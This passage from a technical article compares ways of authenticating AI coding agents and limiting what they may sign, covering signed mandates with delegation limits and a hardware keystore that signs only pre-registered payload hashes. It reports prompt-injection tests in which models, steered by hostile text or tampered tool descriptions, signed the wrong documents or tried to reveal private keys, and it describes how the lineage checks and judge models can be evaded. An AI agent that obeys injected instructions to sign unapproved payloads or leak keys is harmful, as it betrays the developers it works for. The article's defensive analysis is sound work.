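His plan for Macs uses App Attest to prove that a key is in the Secure Enclave, but his authenticator is a system daemon, and Apple's engineer excluded system daemons from App Attest on macOS 27. The daemon could still store keys in the Secure Enclave, but it would need another way to prove this to a remote service. A full app could use App Attest in the developer's session, but coder would then have to run in a sandbox or under a different account to stay separate from the app.

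A person sets the agent's permissions by signing a mandate with their passkey. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the services it may contact, the actions it may take, the lowest acceptable assurance level and an expiry time. It also lists actions that need fresh approval. If coder requests one of these, the daemon sends a description of the action to the developer's phone, and the developer's signature approves only that action. The deployment server can itself verify the mandate and the approval.

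An agent may pass on part of its mandate if the mandate allows delegation. Let *S* be the permitted services, *A* the permitted actions, *t* the expiry time and *L* the minimum assurance level, with subscripts *p* for the parent mandate and *c* for the child. The child mandate has to satisfy four conditions:

*S*_c ⊆ *S*_p, *A*_c ⊆ *A*_p, *t*_c ≤ *t*_p and *L*_c ≥ *L*_p.

Suppose the agent coder may read and change source code until 18:00 and needs at least AL2. It can let a second agent read the code until 15:00 at AL2, but it can't extend the time to 19:00 or lower the requirement to AL1. This narrows authority as the broker's rules for child processes do, but the limits are in signed mandates that a remote service can check.

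Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so he has no measurements of speed or usability. His security analysis is informal. He says the design would have blocked or contained five documented attacks, but calls these judgements qualitative.

An administrator can defeat the lineage check and then get signatures for another program's actions, as long as coder's mandate permits them. Actions that need approval are safer because the developer's passkey can be on another device. But a developer who receives many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. A hijacked coder that the daemon launched passes the lineage check and can take any routine action the mandate permits.

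### Fixing the payload before the agent starts

In Ganesan's design, the developer approves a sensitive action after coder has asked for it. By then coder may have read hostile text, and the developer has to notice that something is wrong with the request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) instead has the operator specify the approved result in advance. The signing key stays in a hardware keystore, such as a TPM or smart card, and a program between the agent and the keystore checks each request.

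Before the agent reads any outside input, the operator computes *c* = H(*m*) for the approved payload *m* and registers *c* with the checking program. When the agent later requests a signature on *m*′, the program permits it only if H(*m*′) = *c*. The agent has no access to the function that registers *c*, so hostile text can't make the keystore sign a different payload, even if it changes what the agent requests.

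This suits a developer who has reviewed an exact patch and wants coder to apply and commit it. If coder has to find and fix the bug itself, there is no patch to hash when it starts, so the checking program holds the signing request until a person approves it. For deployment, the developer could register the hash of a finished release, but not of one that coder hasn't written yet.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with three language models that tend to follow injected instructions. They ran 12 attack scenarios four times on each model, which makes 144 runs, and did this once without the protections and once with them. Without the protections, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded, and with them none did. The 12 scenarios included two kinds of attack, which need separate interpretation:

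- **Substitution attacks** tried to get a signature on the wrong document. The key was in the keystore even in the unprotected runs, so hardware storage alone did not prevent these attacks. The checking program stopped them because a different document has a different hash.
- **Theft attacks** tried to make the agent reveal a private key. The unprotected runs used a key stored in a file, whereas the protected system had no such file.

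With the protections on, the models completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted, though two needed an approval that was automatic in the test.

In other tests, a compromised server altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the operator had not registered a hash. One model signed the wrong document in 26 of 30 runs, and another did so in all 30. When the checking program required a person's approval, neither attack succeeded. However, the tests treated an unanswered request as a refusal, so they show only that the program waits for approval, not that a person would recognise the attack.

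Sambrook and Sovio also tried a second language model as a judge that compared each request with the user's original instruction. No substitution succeeded when the instruction named a document and the wrong file had an unrelated name. When the wrong file's name resembled the expected one, the judge blocked none of 60 runs. It also gave no protection when the instruction didn't name a document, because it had nothing to compare the request with. Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on the hash or a person for the guarantee, and use the judge only to reduce the number of approval requests.

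The design does not protect against a compromised kernel, which could alter the checking program or its stored hash. The operator must also make sure that there is no other way to use the key. If coder could use it through the developer's ordinary Git tools, it would get signatures without any of these checks. The prototype isn't ready for ordinary Git use either, because it signs the project's files and the commit message but not the complete commit object, so a code host would not recognise the result as a normal Git signature.

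A remote service that receives a signature from the keystore can't verify whether anyone registered the payload beforehand. In Ganesan's design, the request includes the person's approval, which the service can check. To combine advance registration with an approval the deployment server can check, the developer could use a passkey on another device to sign the hash of a reviewed release before coder starts. The server would accept only a release with that hash. A laptop compromised afterwards could prevent the deployment but couldn't substitute another release. If the laptop was already compromised during the review, it could show the developer one release and submit the hash of another, so the developer would need to review the release on a separate machine.

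The table compares what a remote service can verify in each design with what it has to take on trust.

| Design | What the service learns | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | The SPIRE server issued a current credential for a registered identity | The laptop's kernel and SPIRE agent identified the process correctly, the rule was specific enough, and nobody copied the credential |
| App Attest | A key belonging to a particular app on an Apple device signed this request | The app examined its inputs properly and was not signing on behalf of another program |
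| Steele's demonstration | A request came from the signed client, which reported an agent or found none | The environment variables were present and accurate |
| Agent Authenticator (not implemented) | The key's assurance level, the limits a person signed, and any approval of this action | The lineage check was correct, nobody with administrator rights interfered, and the person understood what they approved |
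| Keystore with a registered payload | The keystore's key signed this exact payload | Someone reviewed and registered the payload beforehand, the checking program enforced the match, and no other route led to the key |
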